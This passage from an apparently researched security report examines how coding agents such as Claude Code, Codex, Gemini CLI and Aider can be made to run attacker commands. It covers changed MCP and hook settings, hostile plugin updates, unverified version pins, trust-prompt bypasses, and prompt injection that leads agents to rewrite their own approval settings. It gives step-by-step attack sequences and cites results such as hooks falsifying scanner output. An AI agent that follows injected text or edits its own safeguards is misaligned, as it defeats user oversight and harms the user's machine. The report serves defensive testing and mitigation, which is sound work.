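Instruction files can change much more often. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) examined about 100 files that give agents project instructions. Of these, 24 had a single commit, but 31 had between 11 and 20. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 such files by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, which found that developers changed them through frequent small additions. An agent that asked about every edit to these files could well cause the fatigue OpenAI describes.

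GitHub Actions workflows are a better comparison for settings that start programs, because they also contain commands. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) analyzed more than 267,000 change histories and found that developers modify about 7% of workflow files each week. The median gap between updates was 82 days. If agent settings changed at the same rate, a developer with ten projects and one settings file in each would be asked to approve a change less than once a week.

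Some projects would generate many more prompts, since a tenth of those in the study had more than 121 commits affecting their workflows. People also may not read the prompts even when there are few. But prompt fatigue is a weak objection to a check limited to settings that start programs, and a much stronger one to a check that covers every file the agent reads.

### Tying approval to a fingerprint

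Mindgard recommends recording what the user approved as a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to make two different files with the same one. The check works like this:

1. The user approves the project. The harness calculates fingerprints for the settings that can start programs, and for any scripts they refer to, and stores them with the approval.
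2. At the start of the next session, the harness calculates the fingerprints again.
3. If they match, the session starts without a question.
4. If any of them differ, the harness pauses and shows what changed and who committed the change.
5. If the user accepts, the harness stores the new fingerprints. If the user declines, it does not run the changed setting.

In the earlier example, the prompt would show the developer on Tuesday that the documentation server now starts a different program. The name beside the change would be less helpful, because it would probably belong to a trusted colleague whose account the attacker used.

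A fingerprint can reveal that something changed but not what the old version contained. To show the difference, the harness also has to keep a copy of the approved settings or find them in the project's history.

Vendors have to decide how much text each fingerprint covers. Cursor's fix prompts the user again even if only the spacing changes, which is safe but adds needless prompts. Belt suggests a separate fingerprint for each server, covering its command, arguments, environment, web address and connection type. If the harness calculates the fingerprint from the parsed values, reformatting the file doesn't trigger a new prompt.

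Mindgard proposes comparing fingerprints at the start of a session, but Claude Code picks up most edits to its settings files while a session is running. A developer who downloads changes during a session could therefore run a new hook before the next check. To prevent this, the harness would have to compare fingerprints immediately before it starts each program.

The code that a setting runs can change even when the approved text does not. Belt gives the example of a server definition that uses `npx`, a tool that can download a JavaScript package and run it. If an attacker publishes a harmful new version of the package, the command in the project stays the same, so the fingerprint Belt proposes would still match. Naming an exact package version in the definition reduces this risk.

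### What Codex's hook review covers

Codex already fingerprints hooks. OpenAI added this protection in stages, according to Datadog Security Labs. Version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects. Version 0.129.0 began fingerprinting each command hook's definition and skipping the hook until the user reviewed it. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that a user can inspect and approve hooks with the `/hooks` command. Hooks that an organisation's administrators manage don't need the user's approval, because they are already approved under the organisation's policy. Someone running an unattended job can turn off the check with `--dangerously-bypass-hook-trust`, which OpenAI intends for hooks that have already been vetted another way.

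The review would stop Tuesday's attack if the attacker changed a hook's definition, but not if they changed only a script that the definition calls. One of OpenAI's own example hooks calls such a script, a Python file in the project's `.codex/hooks` folder.

To check for this gap, a tester approves a hook whose script writes one harmless marker, edits the script to write a different one, and starts a new session. If the second marker appears without a review, the fingerprint does not cover the script. As a control, the tester then changes the hook's definition, which should make Codex skip the hook.

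Mindgard's proposal would catch changes to scripts that the settings refer to. But a script can load other project files, which can load more. Covering them all could mean asking users for approval again after nearly every code change. Fingerprinting only the script that a hook calls directly is a reasonable compromise, as long as users understand that the check is incomplete.

Reviewing hooks can also cause problems for legitimate projects. Aident's *Codex Desktop Project Hooks Not Running?* describes a user whose session-start hook did not run in the Codex desktop app, even though the project was trusted, and the app gave no warning. The user had to open the command-line version, approve the hook there and restart the app. A team that relies on a hook for a security check could lose that check without noticing. A visible warning would solve this without weakening the review.

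### What the vendors have changed

Codex's hook review did not cover MCP servers when Datadog Security Labs tested it in August 2026. Vaughan says the trust prompt in version 0.147.0 appears once and covers the project's settings, including its MCP servers, so the change that Mindgard reported probably still works. Mindgard considers Codex the easiest of the three agents to fix, because it already computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration and would only need to revoke approval when that fingerprint changes.

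Gemini CLI has a similar division. Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* states that the program fingerprints each project hook's name and command, and warns the user before running one that has changed, for example through `git pull`. Google's sample hook calls a script inside the project, and the fingerprint does not cover the contents of that script. The page describes no such check for MCP servers.

These protections weaken OpenAI's and Google's case for leaving MCP servers out. Both companies accept that trusting a folder is not enough to approve a hook that changes later. A local MCP server carries the same risk, and the available evidence does not suggest that its definition changes more often than a hook's.

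Anthropic appears to have changed less. It describes an approval prompt before Claude Code first uses a project's MCP servers, but doesn't mention a new prompt after a server's definition changes. Claude Code also had no equivalent of Codex's hook review when Datadog tested it in August. Belt tested version 2.1.63, and Anthropic's documentation now refers to versions as late as 2.1.324, so somebody should repeat the test on a current release.

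Another design lets users choose how long their approval lasts. *HookTrustScreen*, a reference page from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes a prompt that lets the user approve the current contents of the hooks file for one session, approve the project permanently, or refuse its hooks. A developer could choose permanent approval for a personal project and one-session approval for a project that many people edit.

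Until the agents check for changes themselves, developers can compare the project's settings files, and any scripts those settings call, with the previous versions after each download and before starting the agent. In Claude Code, `claude mcp reset-project-choices` clears earlier choices about a project's MCP servers, so the next interactive session prompts for them again.

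## Plugin updates that add new commands

The settings that changed in Mindgard's tests were part of the project. A plugin, an add-on that a developer installs into the agent, can also change after the developer has accepted it. The new version comes from whoever controls the plugin's source, so comparing the project's files before each session will not reveal the change.

### How a plugin reaches the developer's machine

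OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) describes a plugin as an installable bundle of skills (written instructions for particular tasks), connections to apps, and MCP server settings. Plugins can also include hooks. According to Red Hat (2026), every part of a Claude Code plugin runs without a sandbox and with the user's full permissions.

Developers find plugins through marketplaces. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that a marketplace is a catalogue file whose entries say where to fetch each plugin, often from a Git repository. The person who maintains the catalogue may have no control over that repository. A hostile update works like this:

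1. The author publishes a harmless plugin, and a developer installs it.
2. The author, or somebody who has taken over the repository, publishes a new version under the same name with an extra hook.
3. The agent downloads the new version, without asking if automatic updates are on.
4. The harness adds the new hook to those it already runs.
5. The next time the hook's event occurs, such as the start of a session, the harness runs the attacker's command.

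The developer made a decision only in step 1, before the hook existed. In *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this sequence in Claude Code with a test plugin. The update added three hooks, and Claude Code loaded them without notifying the user or asking for approval.

### HookPry's 1,000 test runs

Li, Zhang and colleagues built a tool called HookPry to test whether the attack works in other agents. They wrote 40 test cases covering ten goals, such as collecting credentials or altering source code, and HookPry translated each case into each harness's hook format. They ran all 40 cases in each of 25 combinations drawn from seven harnesses and five models.

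Every run used a disposable environment with invented files and credentials. The harness loaded the hook, the researchers sent a request meant to trigger it, and a separate program checked for the intended effect. A run counted as a success only if it passed every check the researchers had set in advance for that case, so starting a process was not enough.

The researchers confirmed the intended effect in 770 runs, or 77.0%. Another 34 runs passed some of the checks, and 196 failed. The last column of the table is the standard deviation of the success rate across the models tested with each harness.

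| Harness | Runs with the intended effect | Variation between models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.5% | 7.1 |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% | 9.4 |
| OpenCode | 90.6% | 4.5 |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% | 1.1 |
| OpenHarness | 71.7% | 9.6 |
| Codex CLI | 65.0% | 0 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 2.5 |

Hooks started in about 82% of runs, so the hook probably never started in most of the unsuccessful runs. Small differences between harnesses deserve little weight because some of the detailed figures are hard to reconcile. In Codex, for example, every attempt to misuse the machine's computing power succeeded, yet the researchers recorded only 87.5% of the steps needed to start those hooks.

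The setup for the Codex test is also unclear, because Codex's hook review should have stopped a hook that arrived in an update. The researchers may have used a version without this review, approved the hooks themselves or turned off the review for unattended runs. Their paper does not explain this or give version numbers for the harnesses. They had reported their findings to all the affected vendors and were still waiting for replies when they wrote the paper.

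### Why the model cannot refuse a hook

The harness runs a hook's command without involving the model, so the model cannot refuse it. A hook for the start of a session runs without any action by the model, but a hook attached to a tool runs only if the model uses that tool. Li, Zhang and colleagues think this explains why the choice of model mattered more in some harnesses than in others. In OpenHarness, the attack succeeded in 62.5% of runs with GitHub Copilot as the model service and in 85.0% with the model Kimi-K2.6.

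A hook can also mislead the model. In one of the study's examples, the model ran a code-checking tool that found serious flaws. A hook that ran after the tool replaced its findings with a clean result, and the model told the user the code was safe. The researchers recommend that harnesses keep each tool's original output so that someone can discover the change.

To compare hooks with an attack that depends on the model, the researchers took 50 attacks from the test collection MCPTox. These attacks hide instructions in tool descriptions, the text an MCP server gives the model to explain what its tools do. The researchers built two hooks for each attack. One carried out the attack directly. The other inserted the malicious description into the model's context and left it to the model whether to use the tool. In Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the direct hooks succeeded in 46 cases (92%)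 and the inserted descriptions in 28 (56%).

The model's decision accounts for only part of the gap, although the researchers give it as the explanation. In 12 of the 22 cases where the inserted description failed, the hook never started, so the model did not receive the text. Of the 38 cases in which the hook started, 28 succeeded (about 74%). The study doesn't report how many of the other ten were refusals. The 56.0% success rate is also a poor estimate of how often attacks through real MCP servers succeed, because a hook delivered the text in this test.

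### What the success rate assumes

The 77.0% figure applies to a developer who has already installed the plugin and received the hostile update. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many developers would install the plugin or receive the update, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of an agent's users an attacker could reach.

HookPry includes a component that words a plugin's name and description so that it appears in more searches. The researchers estimate that without this component, the success rate in their 50-case comparison would fall from 92.0% to 75.6%. They calculated the 75.6% without running the test. Users who find a plugin in a search may also choose not to install it.

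The study is better evidence about the harnesses. It shows that a hook delivered this way can do real damage in all seven harnesses, and that changing the model is an unreliable defence.

### What the scanners missed

The researchers also tested whether security scanners could recognise the malicious plugins. They prepared 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones with similar hooks, then checked them with three static scanners, which read files without running them.

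Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, detected none of the malicious plugins. Semgrep, a code scanner that the researchers set up with five general rules, detected 19. HookPolicy, a set of eight rules they wrote for hooks, detected 20. Together, the three scanners detected 21 and missed the other 19 (47.5%). Semgrep added only one detection to HookPolicy's 20, so running several scanners of this kind may help less than expected.

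None of the three scanners flagged a harmless plugin, but the researchers wrote those plugins themselves and kept them low-risk. Real plugins may use the network or read sensitive files for good reasons, so a scanner could produce more false alarms on them. A clean result from these three scanners is weak evidence that an update is safe, but the study doesn't show that scanning in general fails, because it did not test specialised commercial scanners or ones that watch a plugin run.

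### Pinned versions that agents did not verify

A marketplace can prevent unexpected updates by pinning a plugin, which means recording the exact version to install. For a plugin in a Git repository, the pin is a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one snapshot of the code. A reviewer can inspect that snapshot, and the agent should keep installing it until the marketplace changes the pin.

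Claude Code accepts version pins for plugins from a marketplace, although Red Hat says that its plugins have no version pinning. Until June 2026, Claude Code did not enforce these pins reliably. As Red Hat says, reinstalling an unpinned plugin fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment.

On September 17, 2026, three researchers at the security company AIR Security disclosed a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI handled pins. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* reports that these agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still treat it as the pinned version.

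The attacker could be the plugin's author, someone who has stolen a maintainer's password, or a new owner of the repository. The attack could work even if the marketplace's reviewers did their job properly. AIR Security calls it "zero-click", meaning the victim does not have to do anything. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds the condition that automatic updates are on. The victim must also already have installed the plugin.

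AIR Security has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and it says customers using them were not affected. However, OpenAI's public changes support the finding. Digital Matters found an entry in the Codex 0.146.0 changelog about verifying the versions of plugins that Codex fetches through Git. Digital Matters checked the status of all four agents on September 27.

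| Agent | Fixed version | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix on June 17 |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | AIR Security verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None known | Digital Matters found no matching change in the changelog |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google said on August 4 that it was retiring the program and would not patch it |

The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 do not mention the fix, so users who update manually had no reason to install it quickly. Digital Matters also found no CVE number or vendor advisory for the flaw. GitHub's documentation still described a pinned plugin in Copilot's command-line agent as unaffected by later changes to its repository.

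Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the missing check, which requires the agent to find the commit that the files in a fetched plugin's folder belong to and stop unless that commit matches the pin. AIR Security argues that a marketplace cannot fully fix the problem because the agent turns the pin into files on the user's machine.

Users of Copilot and Gemini CLI can reduce the risk by limiting who may add plugin sources and by checking who controls the repositories behind their pinned plugins, as Digital Matters recommends. Turning off automatic updates lets them inspect a new version before installing it. If the agent keeps a plugin's Git data, they can use Git to find which commit is in the folder and compare its full identifier with the one in the catalogue.

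### Comparing the defences

Verified pinning ensures that developers get the version the catalogue names. It would have stopped Plugin4Shell, and it would delay a HookPry-style update until somebody changed the pin. The delay gives a reviewer time to notice an added hook, but it does not help if the reviewer misses the hook or nobody reviews the plugin. A pinned plugin can also download other code when it runs, such as an unpinned package. Red Hat found the same weakness in projects when it scanned public repositories. Pinning also delays security fixes until the catalogue's maintainer changes the pin.

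If the harness asks the developer to approve each added hook, the developer can judge each one individually. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that HookPry's success rate falls to zero if new hooks cannot inherit the plugin's earlier approval. That result follows from how they define the defence, because a hook that the harness does not load cannot run. They did not test how often developers would approve a hostile hook when asked. To make an informed choice, the developer would need to see the command, the event that triggers it and the plugin it came from.

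The fingerprints that Codex and Gemini CLI use for hooks can detect new commands added by a plugin update, but not changes to the scripts that hooks call. Verified pinning covers every file in the plugin's repository, so it would detect a changed script even if the pin stayed the same.

HookPry's results suggest that limiting what a hook may do can reduce the damage even after a developer approves the wrong one. Across the seven harnesses, the average success rate was 41.7% for goals that needed a remote attacker to control the machine, 55.3% for goals that had to persist after the session, and above 93% both for misusing computing power and for changing settings to gain more privileges. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to restrictions on network and file access, but they did not run the same cases with and without those restrictions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

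A vendor could start by preventing hooks from editing the agent's own settings, because a hook that can edit them may be able to remove other restrictions. Blocking hooks' network access by default would also make it harder to send out stolen credentials. Some legitimate hooks need the network, for example to send a notification, so developers would have to grant exceptions.

Organisations can also decide which plugins their developers may use, but a check made only at installation would miss later changes. Snowflake's *Cortex Code changelog* reports that the company's coding agent now enforces its plugin policy when a user looks for, installs, enables or updates a plugin. A tester can check such a control by installing a harmless plugin from a private marketplace, then publishing an update that adds a hook to leave a harmless marker. If the marker appears after the update without a new approval,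 the agent has extended the old approval to the new command.

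## Errors in deciding whose settings apply

An edited project or an updated plugin can add commands after the user has accepted it. A harness can also make a mistake earlier, when it decides where a setting came from and how much authority to give it. A settings file carries no proof of who wrote it, so the harness relies on the file's location. It treats a file in a machine-wide folder as the administrator's, one in the home folder as the user's, and one in the project folder as the project's. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found four cases where an agent gave a setting more authority than its author should have had.

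### How an agent combines settings

Claude Code merges settings from the organisation, the user and the project. If an option takes one value, Claude Code uses the one from the highest-ranking scope that sets it, but it normally combines lists from all scopes. A low-ranking file can still do harm, because its value applies when no other file sets that option.

A settings file's location matters as much as its rank. Anthropic says nothing can override the organisation's managed settings, so anyone who can write to the file that holds them controls every session on the machine. On Windows, Claude Code therefore reads policies from the user's own part of the registry, the system's database of settings, only if no administrator has set any.

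A tester can check these decisions with three kinds of test:

- Write access: list every path from which the agent reads settings, and try to create or change each file from an ordinary account. If a folder does not exist, find out who can create it.
- Conflicting values: set the same option differently in each scope and see which value takes effect, both before and after answering the trust prompt.
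- Path records: give the agent links and other records that lead from a new folder to a trusted one, and check that the trust prompt still appears.

### A machine-wide file that any Windows user could write

*One Writable Folder, Every User Compromised*, by Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber of Cymulate (2026), describes the same flaw in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Cymulate sells tools for testing security defences.

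Windows programs use the folder `C:\ProgramData` for settings that apply to all users of a machine. By default, any user can create new folders there. A careful program therefore creates its own folder during installation and lets only administrators write to it, or keeps its settings somewhere that Windows already protects, such as `C:\Program Files`. The four agents did neither. Before Anthropic's fix, an attack on a Claude Code user would have gone like this:

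1. Somebody with an ordinary account on a shared machine creates the missing Claude Code folder in `ProgramData` and saves a managed settings file there, containing a hook for the start of a session.
2. A colleague logs in to the same machine and starts Claude Code.
3. The harness finds the file and applies it as the organisation's policy.
4. The hook runs with the colleague's privileges, without a prompt.

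If the colleague is an administrator, the attacker gains administrator privileges. The file stays in place, so the hook runs again in every later session. Because no project is involved, neither the trust prompt nor code review offers any protection.

GitHub Advisory Database's *Insecure System-Wide Configuration Loading Enables Local Privilege Escalation on Windows* (2026) reports that CVE-2026-35603 affects only machines with several users. The "every user" in Cymulate's title therefore means every user of one shared machine. A build server or a shared remote desktop is much more exposed than a laptop with one owner. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 7.3 under CVSS 3.1 and 5.4 under CVSS 4.0.

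Claude Code relied on the assumption that only an administrator could have put a file in the machine-wide location. A tester could have disproved this in minutes by trying to create the missing folder without administrator rights. Checking the permissions of existing files would have missed the flaw, because no file existed there yet.

The vendors responded very differently. The table shows the position on June 17, 2026, when Cymulate published its account.

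| Agent | Affected component | Reported | Vendor's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Managed settings file | January 5, 2026 | Moved the file to a protected folder | Fixed in 2.1.75 |
| Cursor | Machine-wide hooks file | January 12, 2026 | No formal reply in five months | Open |
| Codex CLI | Machine-wide configuration file | February 16, 2026 | Reproduced the flaw, then marked the report "Unresolved" | Open |
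| Gemini CLI | Machine-wide defaults file | Not stated | Promised a change to the documentation | Open |

Anthropic's fix required organisations to move their settings files, so Anthropic emailed affected customers before the change. Kalendarov and colleagues retested Claude Code and confirmed that the fix worked. If an organisation missed the email and left its policy file in the old folder, Claude Code now ignores that file.

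To retest, the tester first tries to write to the new folder from an ordinary account, which should fail. The tester then puts a harmless marker in the old folder, which Claude Code should ignore. Without the second step, a tester could pass a version that reads both folders.

For the other three agents, Kalendarov and colleagues advise administrators to create the relevant folders in `ProgramData` themselves, allow only administrators to write to them, and set an alert for when an ordinary account creates a settings file there. Administrators who use Gemini CLI should not wait for a patch, because Google plans to retire the program.

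### A project setting that skipped the trust prompt

If a tool merges settings too early, a project can control whether the trust prompt appears. GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) explains that Claude Code used to determine the permission mode before deciding whether to show the prompt. The project's shared settings file could set that mode. If the file set it to `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code skipped the trust prompt the first time the user opened the folder and started the session with permission prompts turned off. The flaw is CVE-2026-33068, with a CVSS score of 7.7.

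Claude Code treated the permission mode as the user's choice, although the harness had already merged in the project's value. MITRE's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) classifies this as relying on untrusted input in a security decision. A test with conflicting values would have caught this flaw. The tester selects Manual mode in the user's settings and `bypassPermissions` in the project's, then starts Claude Code in a folder that the user has never trusted. If the trust prompt does not appear, the project's setting has overridden the user's.

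In *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust*, an analysis of this flaw and the next, the developer Crosley writes that the setting had already given the attacker shell access by the time the prompt should have appeared. According to the advisory, which is more cautious, the flaw made it easier for an attacker to run tools without the user's consent. The advisory's wording is more accurate, because `bypassPermissions` does not itself start a program.

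Accounts of the fix also differ. Adversa AI gives two: a block on the setting, and a warning before the setting takes effect. The advisories name 2.1.53 as the fixed version but mention neither a block nor a warning. They describe the flaw as steps happening in the wrong order, which Anthropic could correct without blocking the setting.

Later evidence shows the setting was not blocked at first. Adversa AI saw the warning in version 2.1.129, and Anthropic's documentation from around version 2.1.160 still describes a confirmation prompt before this mode starts. Its current documentation says the setting has no effect in project files. The history below includes the version Anthropic gives for the block.

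| Version | What happens when a project selects `bypassPermissions` |
|---|---|
| Before 2.1.53 | The trust prompt does not appear, and the session starts in that mode |
| 2.1.53 to 2.1.256 | The trust prompt appears, and a separate warning follows before the mode starts |
| 2.1.257 and later | The setting has no effect, and the session starts in Manual mode |

It is unclear whether the warning arrived with version 2.1.53 or already existed. The fix restored the trust prompt but left the setting usable. The block came about 200 version numbers later. A tester with a version from the middle row should see both prompts, in that order.

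### A worktree record that pointed to a trusted folder

Claude Code stores the user's trust decisions by folder path. Each Git worktree is a new folder containing the same project, so users would have to approve every one separately. To avoid this, Claude Code looked up the main repository and checked whether the user had trusted it. Anthropic describes the same approach for saved permission rules, which apply in all of a repository's worktrees.

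Claude Code found the main repository by reading a path from a Git file called `commondir`. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Trust Dialog Bypass via Git Worktree Spoofing Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), it did not check whether the path was genuine. A hostile project could supply a `commondir` file that pointed to a folder the user already trusted. Claude Code would then skip the trust prompt and immediately run the hooks in the project's settings. The flaw, CVE-2026-40068, affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, so it appeared soon after Anthropic had fixed the previous way around the prompt.

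The attacker had to know or guess a path that the victim had trusted. Crosley considers this easy, because many developers keep their work in folders with names like `Projects` or `code` and sometimes trust the whole folder. Crosley's own machine had 18 trusted paths, including one of these parent folders. But the full path usually includes the user's account name, so a guess is more likely to succeed against a chosen person than against everyone who downloads a project. Crosley advises removing trust from parent folders, partly because trusting a parent folder also trusts the projects inside it.

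Claude Code accepted the `commondir` file without verifying that Git had written it. In a genuine worktree, this file is in the main repository's `.git` folder, where someone who controls only the new project cannot place it. A harness can therefore check where the file is stored and whether the main repository lists the worktree. The advisory does not specify which check Anthropic added in version 2.1.84.

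A path-record test would have caught the flaw. The tester trusts one folder, creates a second with a forged record that points to the first, and starts Claude Code in the second. As a control, the tester repeats this with a real worktree, which should still inherit trust if the vendor intends it to. According to the advisory, the victim had to clone the hostile project, but cloning does not copy the sender's `.git` folder, and the advisory does not give the forged file's location. The test should therefore cover both a cloned and a copied folder.

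Links and similar folder names can also let an agent reach files outside its permitted folder. GitLab Advisory Database's *Claude Code Research Preview has a Path Restriction Bypass* (2025) describes an early version that compared only the beginning of a path, so a folder called `app-old` would count as part of the folder `app` beside it. *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists an August 2026 fix for file tools that followed a link even if somebody had redirected it after the permission check. A tester can check for both flaws by using a harmless file outside the permitted folder as the target.

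Crosley proposes a stricter design, in which the harness reads nothing in a project until the user trusts that project, and no folder inherits trust from another. This would have prevented both ways of skipping the trust prompt. People who use worktrees would see more prompts, which Crosley accepts. The design would also delay a project's own prohibitions. Claude Code currently applies these at once, and they can only make a session more restrictive.

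Crosley cites VS Code as proof that the design works, saying it has had no such bypass since version 1.57 introduced its trust prompt. But Sonar found that VS Code still ran Git in untrusted folders until version 1.63. Crosley's suggestion for testing is still sound. A vendor can keep a set of hostile sample projects and reject any build in which the harness reads a marked file before displaying the prompt.

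### Precedence that works as documented

A tester can distinguish a logic error from an unwelcome feature by comparing the agent's behaviour with the vendor's stated rule. Anthropic says that managed settings come from an organisation's administrators and that a project's risky settings take effect only after the user trusts the project. Claude Code broke those rules in all three cases, and Anthropic accepted and fixed each one. Starting a project's MCP server after the user accepts the trust prompt follows Anthropic's rule, so it is not a logic error.

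Some documented rules give projects more influence than users may expect. According to Anthropic, a project can start a terminal session in `acceptEdits` mode, in which the model edits files in the working folder without asking. If a project's file tries to select auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, Claude Code ignores both that choice and the mode in the user's own settings, and uses the built-in default. Since version 2.1.283, that default is auto mode for most interactive terminal sessions.

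These rules suggest that a project could move a user from Manual mode to auto mode with a value that Claude Code officially ignores. A tester can check this by setting the two values and reading the mode in the status bar. To be certain of Manual mode, users can select it at startup with the `--permission-mode` option, which takes priority over the settings files.

A safer rule lets a project make a setting stricter but never looser. Anthropic (2026) adopted such a rule for Remote Control, a feature for operating a session from another device. A project's settings can stop Remote Control from connecting automatically but can no longer make it do so. To test a rule like this, the tester tries both a stricter and a looser value in the project's settings.

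### A project file that Aider treats as the user's own

Aider loads `.aider.conf.yml` from the top folder of a repository and runs commands from it without asking the user. It treats the file like the user's own settings, even when a stranger wrote it. A tester could have found this by putting a harmless marker in the file and opening the project as a user who had never opened it before.

Mindgard says Aider behaves as its developers intended and blames the assumption behind the design. In the three Claude Code cases, Anthropic could restore a rule that already existed. Aider's developers would have to introduce one, for example by making Aider ask the user before it applies a project's configuration file.

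They had not done so by September 2026. Mindgard reported the problem through a public GitHub issue and by email on December 17, 2025, wrote again on January 5, and had received no reply when it published in May. VulnCheck's *aider 0.86.2 Remote Code Execution via .aider.conf.yml* credits another researcher, George Chen, with reporting the same behaviour. It lists every version up to 0.86.2 as affected, as well as the development version that followed. OSV's *aider 0.86.2 Remote Code Execution via .aider.conf.yml* (2026) dates this second report, CVE-2026-85674, to September 4 and gives it a severity score of 8.5.

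Aider loads `.aider.conf.yml` each time it starts, so until a release changes this, developers need to check the file again whenever they download changes to a project.

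## KAIST's analysis of eight agents from input to command execution

In *Takedown*, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, followed the whole path from the text a coding agent reads to the commands it runs (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Most of the audits described so far examined one part of an agent, such as its MCP servers, its calls to Git or its trust prompt. The KAIST researchers analysed eight widely used agents and found 15 security issues. In five of the agents, an attacker could run any command on the user's machine without the user's approval.

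Lee and colleagues posted their paper on September 29, 2025, so the results describe agents from around the middle of that year. Vendors have released many versions since, but the paper's method still applies. The study also covers a kind of flaw that the single-product audits mostly did not cover, in which outside text leads the agent to edit settings that a program later executes.

### Inventory, observation and reverse engineering

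The researchers first listed what each agent could do and where outside text could enter, including through optional features such as MCP servers and tools supplied by editor extensions. They then sketched possible routes from each input to a serious result. They considered one attacker who controls files in the project but nothing else on the machine, and another who controls only material that the agent might fetch, such as a web page.

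Next, they ran the agents and recorded the traffic between each agent and its model through a proxy, as Check Point had done with Claude Code. They also watched for changes in the project's settings file or the agent's database, which can show where an agent stores a choice such as "ask before running commands", and therefore who can change it. To make the agents use many tools, they took prompts from two test collections, AgentDojo and RedCode, and wrote more for file editing and terminal commands.

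A recording shows what an agent did in one run but not the rule it followed, so the third stage was reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions by taking it apart. Lee and colleagues first read the code of some of the five open-source agents, then looked for similar structures in the three closed ones.

Two of the closed agents ran part of their code on the vendor's servers, where the researchers could not read it, so they had only the recordings for those parts. One of these agents had five of the 15 issues, more than any other agent, and the other had none. Finding no issues is weak evidence that the second agent is safe, because the recordings show only how the hidden code handled the inputs that were tried.

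### Fifteen issues in five agents

All eight agents let outside text reach the model as an instruction. For example, every agent loaded rule files (instruction files) from the project, and seven did so without telling the user. The 15 issues mostly concern what the agent could then do.

| Part of the agent | Issues | General cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reading command lines | 5 | The harness misjudged which commands a line contained |
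| Approval | 3 | The agent did not ask, or outside text could turn the question off |
| File access | 3 | The agent read or wrote sensitive files without asking |
| Choice of tools | 2 | The model could still call tools that the user had turned off |
| List of allowed commands | 1 | The harness compared commands with the list incorrectly |
| Display of diagrams | 1 | Drawing a diagram could send data to an outside server |

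The researchers ran commands of their choice in five of the eight agents under default settings. In four, they could also steal files from anywhere on the machine. The attacks needed no approval after the hostile text arrived, but somebody still had to give the agent a task that led it to fetch that text, such as looking something up.

All 15 issues were in five of the eight agents. The other three may still be unsafe, because the researchers left out reports that vendors considered intended behaviour, and one of the three by default ran commands without asking.

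Vendors had fixed two of the issues and assigned them CVE numbers by the time the paper appeared. The paper's list marks three more as duplicates of earlier reports (the text has two) and gives no outcome for the other ten. Lee and colleagues replaced the agents' names with labels because they were still working with the vendors, and they gave no version numbers. As a result, developers cannot look up the agent they use, and later testers do not know which release to compare with a current one.

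### Why the parts needed testing together

A tester who examined each component alone could reasonably have passed several of them. An agent has to read web pages to look things up and edit project files to write code, and a setting that turns off approval prompts is useful in a disposable environment. However, one of the eight agents kept that setting in a project file that it could edit. Together, the three features let a web page influence whether the user would see a prompt.

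Data theft also needed more than one component. Three agents could read files outside the project without asking, and all but one of the agents with file tools mishandled links that pointed outside it. A secret read this way reaches only the model unless another feature, such as the web-fetching tool, sends it elsewhere.

The study also found that one agent's approval rules differed between its built-in tools and those added by editor extensions. The agent let each extension set whether its tools required the user's approval, and seven of the ten most-installed extensions that offered tools did not require it. One of the seven was a Microsoft web search extension, although the agent's own tool for fetching web pages always required approval. A tester who tried only the built-in tools would have missed this difference.

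Lee and colleagues say earlier studies were fragmented, and their comparison lists none that covered more than two agents. They did not test the same agents with and without the combined analysis, so it is unknown how many of the 15 issues it added. The complete attacks are better evidence for the approach, because several depended on two components that looked acceptable separately.

A defence can stop the attack by blocking any necessary step. The researchers discuss models trained to separate instructions from data, but this training would not help with rule files, which are supposed to contain instructions. They also doubt filters that rely on a model's judgement, because they deceived one agent's model-based approval check. They suggest instead a separate program that checks each tool call against fixed rules before the agent acts on it. Outsiders cannot easily add such a program to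 an agent that communicates with its vendor's servers in a private format, as two of the eight did.

They also recommend isolating the agent from the rest of the machine. One agent already blocked network access at the operating system level, but this stopped legitimate connections too.

### Settings that the agent writes itself

Two of the 15 issues involved configuration files that the agent could overwrite. One agent's file controlled approval prompts, and the other's contained the commands that start MCP servers.

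This kind of attack begins with prompt injection, so the same attempt may fail once and succeed the next time. Once the model has changed the settings file, the harness or the code editor acts on the new setting as it would on any other. Reviewing the project before opening it does not help, because the hostile setting has not been written yet.

Several public CVEs from 2025 record flaws of this kind.

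| Settings the agent could write | Products and CVEs |
|---|---|
| The agent's MCP servers | Cursor (CVE-2025-54135) |
| The code editor's settings | GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773), Cursor (CVE-2025-54130), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53536), Zed (CVE-2025-55012) |
| Files that describe an editor workspace | GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-64660), Cursor (CVE-2025-61590), Roo Code (CVE-2025-58372) |

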